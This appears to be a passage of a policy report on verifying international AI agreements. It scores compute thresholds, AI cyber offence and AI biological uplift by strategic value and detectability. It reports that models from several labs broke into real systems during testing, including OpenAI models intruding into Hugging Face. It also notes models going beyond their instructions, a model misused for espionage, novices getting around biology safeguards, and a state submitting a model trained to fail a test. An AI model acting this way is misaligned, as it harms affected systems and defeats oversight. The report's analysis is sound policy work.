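Companies can also disclose things that satellites cannot detect. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and send the state government summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally. The act also protects employees who raise concerns.

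New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report any incident within 72 hours.

These laws would help a treaty mainly by getting companies used to reporting and by protecting whistleblowers, whom both Scher and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* consider important. They would give other countries little early warning, because neither requires a developer to announce a training run before it starts, and incident reports go to state officials rather than foreign governments. They also do not cover secret military projects or foreign laboratories that do no business in either state. California's threshold, like any other, will become less useful over time because developers will be able to build models as capable as today's with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

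### Compute as a proxy for harm

The discussion so far treats compute as a sign of danger. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) objects that governments adopted this measure because chips are easy to count, and that it is a poor guide to which systems can hurt people. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI justified its rules by the risk of biological, chemical and cyber attacks, but it set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Gupta and Reddie point out that Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. No compute threshold would cover those models, or the set of images that someone in China has compiled for training software to pick out radar and missile equipment on US and allied destroyers.

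Gupta and Reddie add that a rule without a clear definition of harm is easy to bargain away. In January 2025 the US government published limits on exporting chips and model weights. Within four months it announced it would withdraw them, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by what a system can do or what its user intends, and measure it with regularly updated tests.

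The objection is strongest for narrow military systems, which never needed large training runs. It is weaker for abilities that appear first in the largest general models, since compute indicates who is likely to get them early. The proposed replacement, testing what a model can do, measures danger more directly, but it works only if the owner cooperates or publishes the model, and a state that is cheating on a treaty will not provide access. Compute is a rougher sign, but outsiders can sometimes observe it without the developer's cooperation. A treaty could use compute to choose which developers to examine, and tests to decide what they may do with their models.

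### Scores for the shared signs

These scores are for a state that may have something to hide. The two columns follow the earlier split between outside monitoring and the most intrusive inspections that states would plausibly accept.

| Sign | Outsiders alone | With inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Production of advanced chips | High | High |
| Location of chips already sold | Low to medium | High if declared, low to medium if not |
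| Data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents | Medium to high | High if declared, medium to high if not |
| Data centre of 10,000 | Medium | High if declared, medium if not |
| Data centre of 1,000 or fewer | Low | High if declared, low if not |
| What a known data centre is computing | Low | Low to medium now, perhaps high by 2030 |
| Research on algorithms | Low | Low to medium |
| Copies of finished weights | Low | Low |
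| Open release | High, but only after development | Same |

The scores for data centres are the most likely to change. Better chips and algorithms will push more dangerous work into the lower rows, while governments could raise the scores by keeping better records of where chips are. Barnett recommends that new chips report their location through a tamper-resistant mechanism and not work without it, and that small buyers rent computing from large providers instead of owning chips. Both measures would have to start before the chips are sold. They would do little about the millions of chips already in use, which governments would still have to find through declarations and a search.

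## Placing cyber offence

The map's cyber entry is the ability to break into a well-defended network when given only a high-level goal, one of the two abilities for which OpenAI rates a model Critical. The actor is a major state that holds a model's weights or can compel the company that does. The main route to this ability is a general frontier model. Two cheaper routes, a fine-tuned specialist model and an ordinary model with added tools, get separate scores.

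### What current models can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models' offensive cyber ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines. According to The Decoder, the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The network was weakly defended, and its builders had deliberately left a way in.

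The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range. Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised on the design, experts reviewed the defences, and the builders left no deliberate way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the results:

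| Model | Runs solved | Median cost of a solved run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but a model with a 78 per cent success rate would do the same about one time in 20. The institute also noted that both Astra models formed and tested their own hypotheses and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen before on its ranges.

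The test had several limits. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks, and it had automated defences but no staff watching for intruders. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. This hardly matters here, because a state that holds the weights can remove the safeguards too. The lack of human defenders matters more, because a spy has to avoid notice for months.

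Real systems are still harder for AI models to attack than simulated ones. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws and did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels. GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any at the top level.

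The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every four to five months before Mythos Preview. Standard tests may understate what models can do. The institute and Irregular found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the token budget that tests normally allow, so a state that spends more than the testers did should expect better results.

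The institute has not yet run models from other companies, such as Claude and Gemini, on Zero Energy. Anthropic said its September 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, had the strongest cyber abilities of any it had released.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

States and criminals already use these abilities. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

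Officials in Britain took longer to see an effect on the number of attacks. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses and used automated hacking software that security testers had originally built, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

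Some attacks had no human attacker. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during testing by their developers, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. In one case, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of the intrusion only a week later, according to Fortune (2026), and then paused training new models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such incidents.

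### Strategic value

Espionage and sabotage need separate scores. Both require access and secrecy, but sabotage also requires causing the right damage at the right time without harming anyone else.

Cyber offence has its strongest record in espionage. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid code in an update to SolarWinds' widely used network-management software and got into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. Such intrusions can give a government many secrets at little risk to its own people.

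Sabotage has been less reliable. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged perhaps a thousand Iranian centrifuges but spread to computers in other countries. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread worldwide and caused about $10 billion in damage, some of it to Russian companies. A major power can usually attack the same targets with missiles, which are easier to aim.

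For a state without such forces, cyber offence can be worth much more. North Korea uses it to earn money under sanctions, and the FBI blamed the country for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

The table scores cyber offence for a major power and gives the likely effect of AI on each answer.

| Question | Score | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | High for espionage, medium for sabotage | Raises it: more targets at once |
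| Reliability | Medium to high for espionage, low to medium for sabotage | Raises it for getting in; unclear against alert defenders |
| Control over the effect | Medium | Unclear: models have gone beyond their instructions |
| Lack of substitutes | High for espionage, low to medium for sabotage | Little change |
| Exclusivity | Medium | Lowers it: open models follow within months |
| Duration | Low for a single flaw, medium for the skill | Shortens the life of each flaw but speeds up the search for new ones |
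| Defensive use | High | Raises it |
| Economic worth | High for a general model, medium for a specialist | Raises it |

AI also affects cost and deniability, two things that make cyber offence attractive to governments, though neither has its own row in the table. A solved run on Zero Energy cost less than a few hours of a human expert's time. Deniability probably improves when many groups use the same models and tools, because investigators identify attackers partly by their habits. However, an attacker who rents access to a commercial model leaves records with the company, which is how Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign.

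People who rate cyber weapons below other weapons usually do so because software flaws are short-lived. An attacker can no longer use a flaw once the software's maker learns of it and users install the fix, but this can take a long time. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used one flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. AI is shortening that period by helping makers find flaws sooner. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the team maintaining the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

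A shorter life need not leave an attacker with fewer flaws. At a steady rate,

usable flaws = flaws found per year × years each one lasts

In a hypothetical example, a team finds 10 flaws a year and each lasts three years, so it has about 30 at any time. If AI lets the team find 60 a year but each now lasts only six months, it still has about 30. The team can no longer rely on its stockpile, so it depends on its ability to keep finding new flaws. A treaty that made states destroy their stockpiles would then remove little of their capability, while one that took away the models would remove nearly all of it.

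### The dispute over defensive use

A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, and people disagree about which side gains more. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, so attacks will probably grow faster than automated defences, as Martin reports. A hospital must check that its live systems will still work before it lets a program change them, whereas an attacker does not care what breaks. Many owners also install fixes late or never.

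However, software owners can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and the supply of old flaws may be limited. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software that automated tools had already tested for millions of hours. Once a maintainer fixes a flaw, attackers cannot use it on updated systems.

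Both arguments may be right at different times. Attackers probably gain while software owners work through a backlog of old flaws, and defenders may gain later if new software contains fewer flaws. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) makes the narrower claim that AI will very probably increase the speed and scale of attacks but is unlikely to change what attackers want.

The dispute over whether AI favours attack or defence matters a great deal for public safety, but it has little effect on the strategic value score. A state that gives up the capability alone loses heavily either way, because rivals can break into its networks more easily than before if AI favours attack, and it loses the best tool for protecting those networks if AI favours defence. A joint ban would be more attractive if AI favours attack, because both sides would escape a danger, but each would still have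 to trust the other to comply.

### Who could see the capability being built

Developing cyber offence produces no distinctive outward sign. Anthropic attributed any cyber skill in the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 to general abilities, and probably not to targeted training, as it had with Mythos Preview. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a large training run whether the model will be good at hacking, and the two cheaper routes give them even less to observe.

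Legitimate security work also looks almost the same as an attack. Companies hire testers, known as red teams, to break into their networks and report what they find. The testers use the same skills and much of the same software as criminals, and the owner's permission is often the only difference. Even a developer that can read every request has trouble telling legitimate requests from criminal ones. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop the user's work. An inspector from a rival state would know much less about who the users were and why they were asking.

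Inspection would also be unusually damaging to the inspected country. A navy still has its guns after an inspector counts them, but a cyber tool can lose its value once an inspector sees how it works, because the inspector's government can fix the flaw it depends on. That government could also copy the tool. After unknown people published the NSA's Windows tool in 2017, North Korean hackers built it into WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world. Cyber tools therefore fall in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone.

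Negotiators might reduce what a state must disclose by testing the model's ability instead of inspecting the tools. A state could run its model on a range that both sides had built, inside a sealed computer that reported only whether the model had succeeded. This would work like the X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory. But the test would cover only the model the state submitted, and the state could submit a weak one or one trained to fail. An inspector would need some way to confirm that the submitted model was the one the state used.

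### Who could name the attacker afterwards

Seeing a capability built and naming an attacker are separate tasks, and governments are much better at the second. They have often succeeded, though it has taken months:

| Attack | Began | Victims noticed | Governments formally named the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | May 2017 | At once | December 2017: North Korea |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | At once | February 2018: Russia |
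| SolarWinds | Early 2020 | December 2020 | April 2021: Russia |

Investigators in these cases relied on reused code, servers and working habits, and on secret intelligence that governments did not publish in full. The accused states denied responsibility. Attribution therefore tends to convince allies more than neutral countries.

Identifying the attacker also does not establish whether its hackers used a frontier model, an open one or no AI at all. Enforcement could therefore rely on attribution under a treaty on conduct, which would apply however the attacker got in, but not under a treaty that banned possession of a Critical-level model.

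### What states have agreed so far

No treaty limits the cyber weapons that a state may develop or possess. The closest rule, in the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, applies to private people. It requires the countries that join it to outlaw making, selling or possessing hacking tools with the intent to commit a crime, and it exempts authorised testing. The drafters defined the offence by purpose because they could not define a forbidden tool by its features.

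Export controls ran into the same difficulty. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added systems for building, delivering and controlling "intrusion software" to its control lists, to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. When the United States published a draft rule in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need an export licence to report a flaw to a foreign software maker or share a testing tool with a colleague abroad. That year HP withdrew as sponsor of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal burden of Japan's version of the rules.

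The US government dropped its draft and went back to the other members. In 2017 they exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and the US rule took effect in 2022. These exemptions removed much of the harm to legitimate work, but licensing officers still have to judge an exporter's purpose from what the exporter declares. Governments also remain free to approve sales, and the controls don't limit what they may build for themselves.

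States have made more progress on rules of conduct. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms, and the UN General Assembly endorsed them that December. Under these norms, states should not, for example, damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack its computer emergency response teams. Later talks were open to all UN members. They confirmed the norms in 2021 and ended in July 2025 with an agreement to set up the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum with no inspectors and no power to punish violations.

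Russian hackers cut off power in parts of Ukraine in the same month that the General Assembly endorsed the norms. The American and Chinese presidents had also promised in September 2015 that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies afterwards, but the decline had begun a year earlier, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

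This record fits the map's prediction that states will not agree to limit a valuable capability that is hard to detect, but the confirmation is weak because politics also explains it. Russia has called for a binding treaty on information security since the late 1990s. Western governments have resisted, partly because they suspect Moscow wants a legal basis for controlling what people read online. They might have refused even if verification had been easy.

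### The placement

| Entry | Strategic value | Detectability by outsiders alone | Detectability with tolerable inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| General frontier model that can hack | High | Medium to high for the training run, low for the hacking skill | Medium |
| Specialist fine-tuned for attack | Medium to high | Low | Low to medium |
| Ordinary model with added tools | Medium to high | Low | Low |

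Cyber offence therefore belongs in the corner of the map where no treaty on development is predicted. The two cheaper routes have a range of scores for strategic value because nobody has shown how well models perform against alert defenders. A major power with other means of sabotage should score them nearer to medium, and a state such as North Korea should score them high.

The value score would fall if defenders fixed the backlog of old flaws, or if every state had equally good tools and gained less from having them, though the loss from going without them would remain. The score would rise if models could stay hidden from human defenders on a live network, which the AI Security Institute has not yet tested on Zero Energy.

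The development of advanced hacking capability would be easier to detect if it continued to need the largest training runs, because governments could at least list the developers who might have it. Open models make this less likely. The AI Security Institute found that the best of them were four to five months behind the leading closed models on a set of cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests. If that gap held, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by about February 2027. The institute warns that the finding cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. If one does, governments will no longer be able to tell who has the capability by monitoring training runs.

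### Sparing hospitals

States can rarely see the capability but can often see its effects, so the obvious alternative is to limit its use. A rule against attacking hospitals is the easiest to defend, because a state gives up almost nothing of military value by accepting it, and its own hospitals are as exposed as everyone else's. The rule needs no inspectors, so states would not have to reveal their tools. In 2021, UN members named health care as an example of protected infrastructure, so negotiators could start from agreed language.

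Critics reply that other states would learn of a violation only after patients had suffered. Hackers may also get into a hospital's network and wait. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure systems for at least five years, apparently to be ready for sabotage in a crisis. A rule against causing damage does not forbid keeping such access, and a defender who finds an intruder may not be able to tell whether the aim is spying or sabotage.

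A rule also does not bind criminals or prevent accidents. In May 2021 a ransomware gang crippled Ireland's health service. The gang later handed over the decryption key without payment, but hospitals still took months to recover. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals although nobody seems to have aimed it at them. AI makes both problems worse because it lets less skilled groups attack more targets and lets software attack without a person choosing each target.

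A conduct rule can work by deterrence, which weakens the objection about timing. A state considering an attack on a hospital cares whether others will eventually name and punish it, and an eight-month delay may not change its decision much. The weakness of past punishments matters far more, since they have mostly been sanctions and criminal charges against officers who will never stand trial. Governments that want states to follow the rule would have to agree in advance on a heavier response and on the evidence that would trigger it. They would also have to hold states responsible for the gangs they shelter, which another of the 2015 norms already covers in general terms.

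## Placing biological uplift

Biological uplift needs two entries on the map because AI would help novices and state laboratories in different ways. The novice entry covers a person or small group with basic scientific training who uses a general chatbot to make and spread a known biological weapon. The state entry covers an experienced government programme that uses biological design tools to create a new or improved weapon. These tools are AI models, trained on biological data such as gene and protein sequences, that predict how a molecule will behave or propose new molecules. Drug researchers use them routinely.

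Anthropic makes a similar distinction with two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

### What the models know

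Leading models surpassed human experts on written tests some time ago. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory problems, often with images, and test takers get credit only for picking out every correct statement in a list. Experts, who could use any resource except AI and their colleagues, averaged 0.221. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 in September 2026.

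Models can also do practical work on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested eight models on tasks such as designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot, and compared them with 175 hours of work by human experts. The models matched or beat the experts.

The newest models show no clear improvement over their predecessors on biology tests. Mythos 5.1 scored about the same on virology as Mythos 5, and SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra, with no distinct jump in biological ability. But a novice can only use the information they can get from a model and apply by hand, so trials with people are better evidence for where biological uplift belongs on the map.

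### Trials with novices

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems. Some could use several leading models and others only the internet, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the task sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

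Laboratory work gave a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked four hours a day in a laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus, without using a dangerous one. They had a list of goals but no instructions. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned half of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

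| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' and forecasters' prediction for completing the three core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actually completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily be due to chance, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It can rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further through almost every procedure, even when they did not finish it.

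A small gain on each task could add up to a large one over a whole project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by

1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42 ≈ 2.9

Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of only 1.32 for the core sequence, with a wide uncertainty range. One likely reason is that AI helped most with growing cells, which many people managed without it, and helped little with the harder tasks, which nearly everyone failed. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

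Earlier trials were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them. In a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, 15 teams planned attacks, and those with AI did not do significantly better. Anthropic's 2025 laboratory test had only eight participants and found no uplift. On a planning task, however, Anthropic found that people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. The evidence therefore supports a large gain in planning and analysis and a small, uncertain one in laboratory work.

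All these results come from models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, because later models make fewer errors and novices will get better at using them. Their trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would be hard for a novice with or without AI.

### What Aum Shinrikyo could not do

The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical test of what knowledge alone achieves. It had thousands of members, a great deal of money and a biological programme run by a trained scientist. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have died from them. In 1993 it sprayed bacteria from the roof of its own building, but they belonged to a harmless strain used in vaccines. The cult then turned to chemical weapons, and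 its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands.

The cult had read the scientific literature, and it failed because of poor materials, poor technique and poor judgement about its own results. This supports the view that information is not the main obstacle. However, a patient expert adviser might have caught some of those mistakes, and a good chatbot is more like an adviser than a library. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 show how much the attacker's skill and access to material matter. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory, who already had both.

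### What AI adds to a skilled team

A model is more useful to someone with the training to tell when it is wrong. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked biology experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Mythos 5.1 made tenfold scaling errors and overstated what its designs could do. It readily corrected itself when challenged, but users without the expertise to challenge it carried the errors forward.

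Anthropic also tested whether AI could stand in for specialists on a defensive task, protecting a crop against an invented engineered disease. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to write a plan. Specialists in plant disease did slightly better than general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Version 5.2, released in November, did slightly better. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the teams' reports on one task would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

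Anthropic has concluded each time that its models fall short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees about version 5.2 but complains that nobody has said what score would meet the threshold. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that the judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. A government trying to place the capability on the map has the same difficulty, since the developer sets the threshold and chooses the tests.

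Biological design tools help with a narrower part of the work. They can suggest a molecule with a wanted property, but someone still has to make and test it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a 2022 case in which researchers reversed a model built to find safe medicines, and it proposed lethal compounds. The researchers did this as a warning and made none of the compounds. A state with experienced scientists, test facilities and animals could follow up such suggestions far more easily than a novice.

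The boundary between chatbots and design tools is also becoming less clear. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, with only high-level human direction, had trained a biology model that outperformed a model 100 times larger recently published in *Science*. A state with access to the chatbot without its safeguards would need fewer machine learning specialists to build its own design tools.

### The safeguards developers have switched on

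Developers added biological safeguards before they had proof that their models were dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer, as High capability in biology. OpenAI defines High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and called the decision precautionary.

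Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its biology classifier sent many harmless questions about symptoms and schoolwork to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company retrained the classifier in August 2026 and cut these diversions by about 85 per cent. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic explained that a malicious user can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research, and that some ordinary research involves dangerous material. For example, scientists must grow a germ to make a live vaccine against it.

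Professional researchers can apply for fuller access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offers vetted biomedical research organisations the less restricted Mythos version. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) likewise describes trust-based access to a life sciences model.

These measures are aimed at customers. Anthropic judges that, with them in place, the remaining risk of catastrophe from known weapons is low but not negligible. The measures don't restrain a government that holds the weights, and they offer no protection once someone openly publishes a comparable model.

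### Is a state arms race coming?

If AI makes biological weapons better or cheaper, states might want them more, and the value score would have to rise. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) argues that this is very unlikely. It estimates that only about two dozen countries have had organised programmes since 1900, peaking at ten at once in the late 1970s. Most programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union learned to spread agents over large areas, and the only large-scale use was by Japan against China in the Second World War.

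Cross and Carus think the main reason for this record is that biological weapons have little military use. They give less weight to moral disapproval, because states readily give up weapons they consider useless. They also reject the idea that biological weapons are a poor country's nuclear bomb. A weapon deters only if the enemy knows about it, and a state cannot announce one that a near-universal treaty forbids. An arms race needs rivals who can compare their strength, as Britain and Germany did by counting battleships. Large biological programmes are hard to compare this way because they tend to keep factories in reserve instead of stockpiles that could be counted.

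Critics accuse those who expect an arms race of technological determinism, the belief that states adopt a weapon because science makes it possible. Biology has advanced enormously, but the number of suspected biological weapons programmes has not risen with it. In April 2025 the US government attributed offensive programmes to Russia and North Korea and had concerns about Iran and China.

Cross and Carus count few programmes, but they also say that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small secret ones, and that Western governments missed the extent of Japan's programme and badly underestimated the Soviet one. If most programmes would stay hidden, a low count of known ones does not establish that few exist. Non-use is also weak evidence that the weapons are useless, since states that had nuclear weapons, or feared them, had other reasons to hold back.

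Their argument about motives is stronger because it doesn't depend on the count. AI might make an agent more dangerous without making it easier to aim or quicker to act, the defects that led American officials to give up the weapons. COVID-19 also recently showed every government how a contagious disease spreads across borders. Cross and Carus do expect some states to use biological agents for assassination, sabotage, and attacks on crops or livestock, where small amounts are enough and the attacker can deny involvement.

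### Strategic value

The table scores a biological weapon developed with AI, because the uplift is only as valuable as the weapon it leads to. The middle column describes a hypothetical state that could target the weapon's effects or vaccinate its own people beforehand.

| Question | Most states | A state that could confine the effects | A group that wants mass death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Medium: may kill many, but slowly | High: could weaken an enemy without open war | High |
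| Reliability | Low: weather, treatment and chance all interfere | Low to medium: hard to test in secret | Low |
| Control over the effect | Low | High, by assumption | Not needed |
| Lack of substitutes | Low: missiles and cyberattacks act faster | Medium: few other deniable ways to do as much harm | Medium to high |
| Exclusivity | Low: rivals could copy it | Low to medium | Not needed |
| Duration | Low to medium: vaccines and treatments follow | Medium | One use may be enough |
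| Defensive use | Low: a secret weapon does not deter | Low | Low |
| Economic worth | Low, if medical research stays legal | Same | None |
| **Overall** | **Low, or negative** | **Medium, perhaps high** | **High** |

The score for most states can be negative because building the weapon creates dangers for its owner. An accident could infect the owner's population, and a successful design could spread to rivals or armed groups that have less to lose. A state could therefore be safer if no one, including itself, had the capability.

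The middle column depends on a state being able to control a biological weapon's effects, which no state is known to be able to do. Before attacking with a contagious disease, a government would have to vaccinate its people and its allies without explaining why, and a campaign that large would be hard to miss. The disease might then change enough to evade the vaccine. Targeting a particular population looks even harder, because people mix and their genes overlap. Attacks on an enemy's crops would be easier to confine. A government that wrongly believed it could control the effects would still value the weapon highly.

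Very few armed groups belong in the last column. Most want political support, territory or money, and a pandemic would bring them none of these. Cross and Carus think that only apocalyptic groups would seek one, and report that searches for such groups today have found none. Still, a single group could be enough to cause a pandemic, and governments would discover it by watching people rather than technology.

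### What outsiders could see

Biological design tools can need far less computing power than chatbots. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than for general models. A site too small to notice from outside could perform that many operations in about a month. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and contributed to a Nobel Prize, needed even less. Google DeepMind trained it on 128 processor cores in about 11 days, and a state could train a similar tool in a university basement.

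The purpose of the work would be as hard to see as the computing. A tool that predicts how a virus enters a cell is useful for developing vaccines, and the same university may do medical research and also work for the army. Biotechnology falls in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, as Cross and Carus also note.

The training run for a general chatbot is easier to notice, but only the company running the finished model can see how a novice uses it. The company can keep records and look for suspicious patterns. If the novice runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no one else can see that use.

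The laboratory stage leaves more evidence. A programme has to buy equipment, grow material, test it, store it and employ people who might talk. A large military programme also needs special munitions, trained units and exercises, which Cross and Carus regard as the most observable signs. The Soviet programme used real medical work as cover, but an accident and a defector eventually exposed it. Such evidence helps only if somebody recognises it. In 1993 neighbours complained about the smell from Aum Shinrikyo's building, and local officials collected samples, but scientists identified the bacteria only years later.

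Automation could reduce these traces. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes earlier demonstrations in which AI systems planned and carried out physical experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can do alone. A programme that relied on robots would employ fewer people who might defect, but much automated equipment belongs to commercial "cloud laboratories", which run experiments for remote customers and could keep a record of each one.

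### Three places to apply controls

A government that wants to keep novices from obtaining a biological weapon can intervene at the AI model, the supplier of genetic material or the laboratory.

| Control point | Who operates it | What it does well | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | AI developers | Stops or records requests from ordinary users | Open-weight models, and states that hold the weights |
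| DNA synthesis screening | Companies that make DNA to order | Works whichever model the customer used | Suppliers that do not screen, and designs unlike anything on the list |
| Laboratories | Governments, universities and companies | Covers the physical work that every weapon needs | Secret state laboratories, and small private ones |

DNA synthesis screening relies on many researchers buying genetic material instead of making it. The supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, issued the third version of its screening protocol in September 2024. The US government published its own framework in April 2024, aimed mainly at buyers with federal research money, and the Trump administration ordered a revision in 2025. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* also mentions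 a 2026 Senate measure on screening, the Biosecurity Modernisation and Innovation Act.

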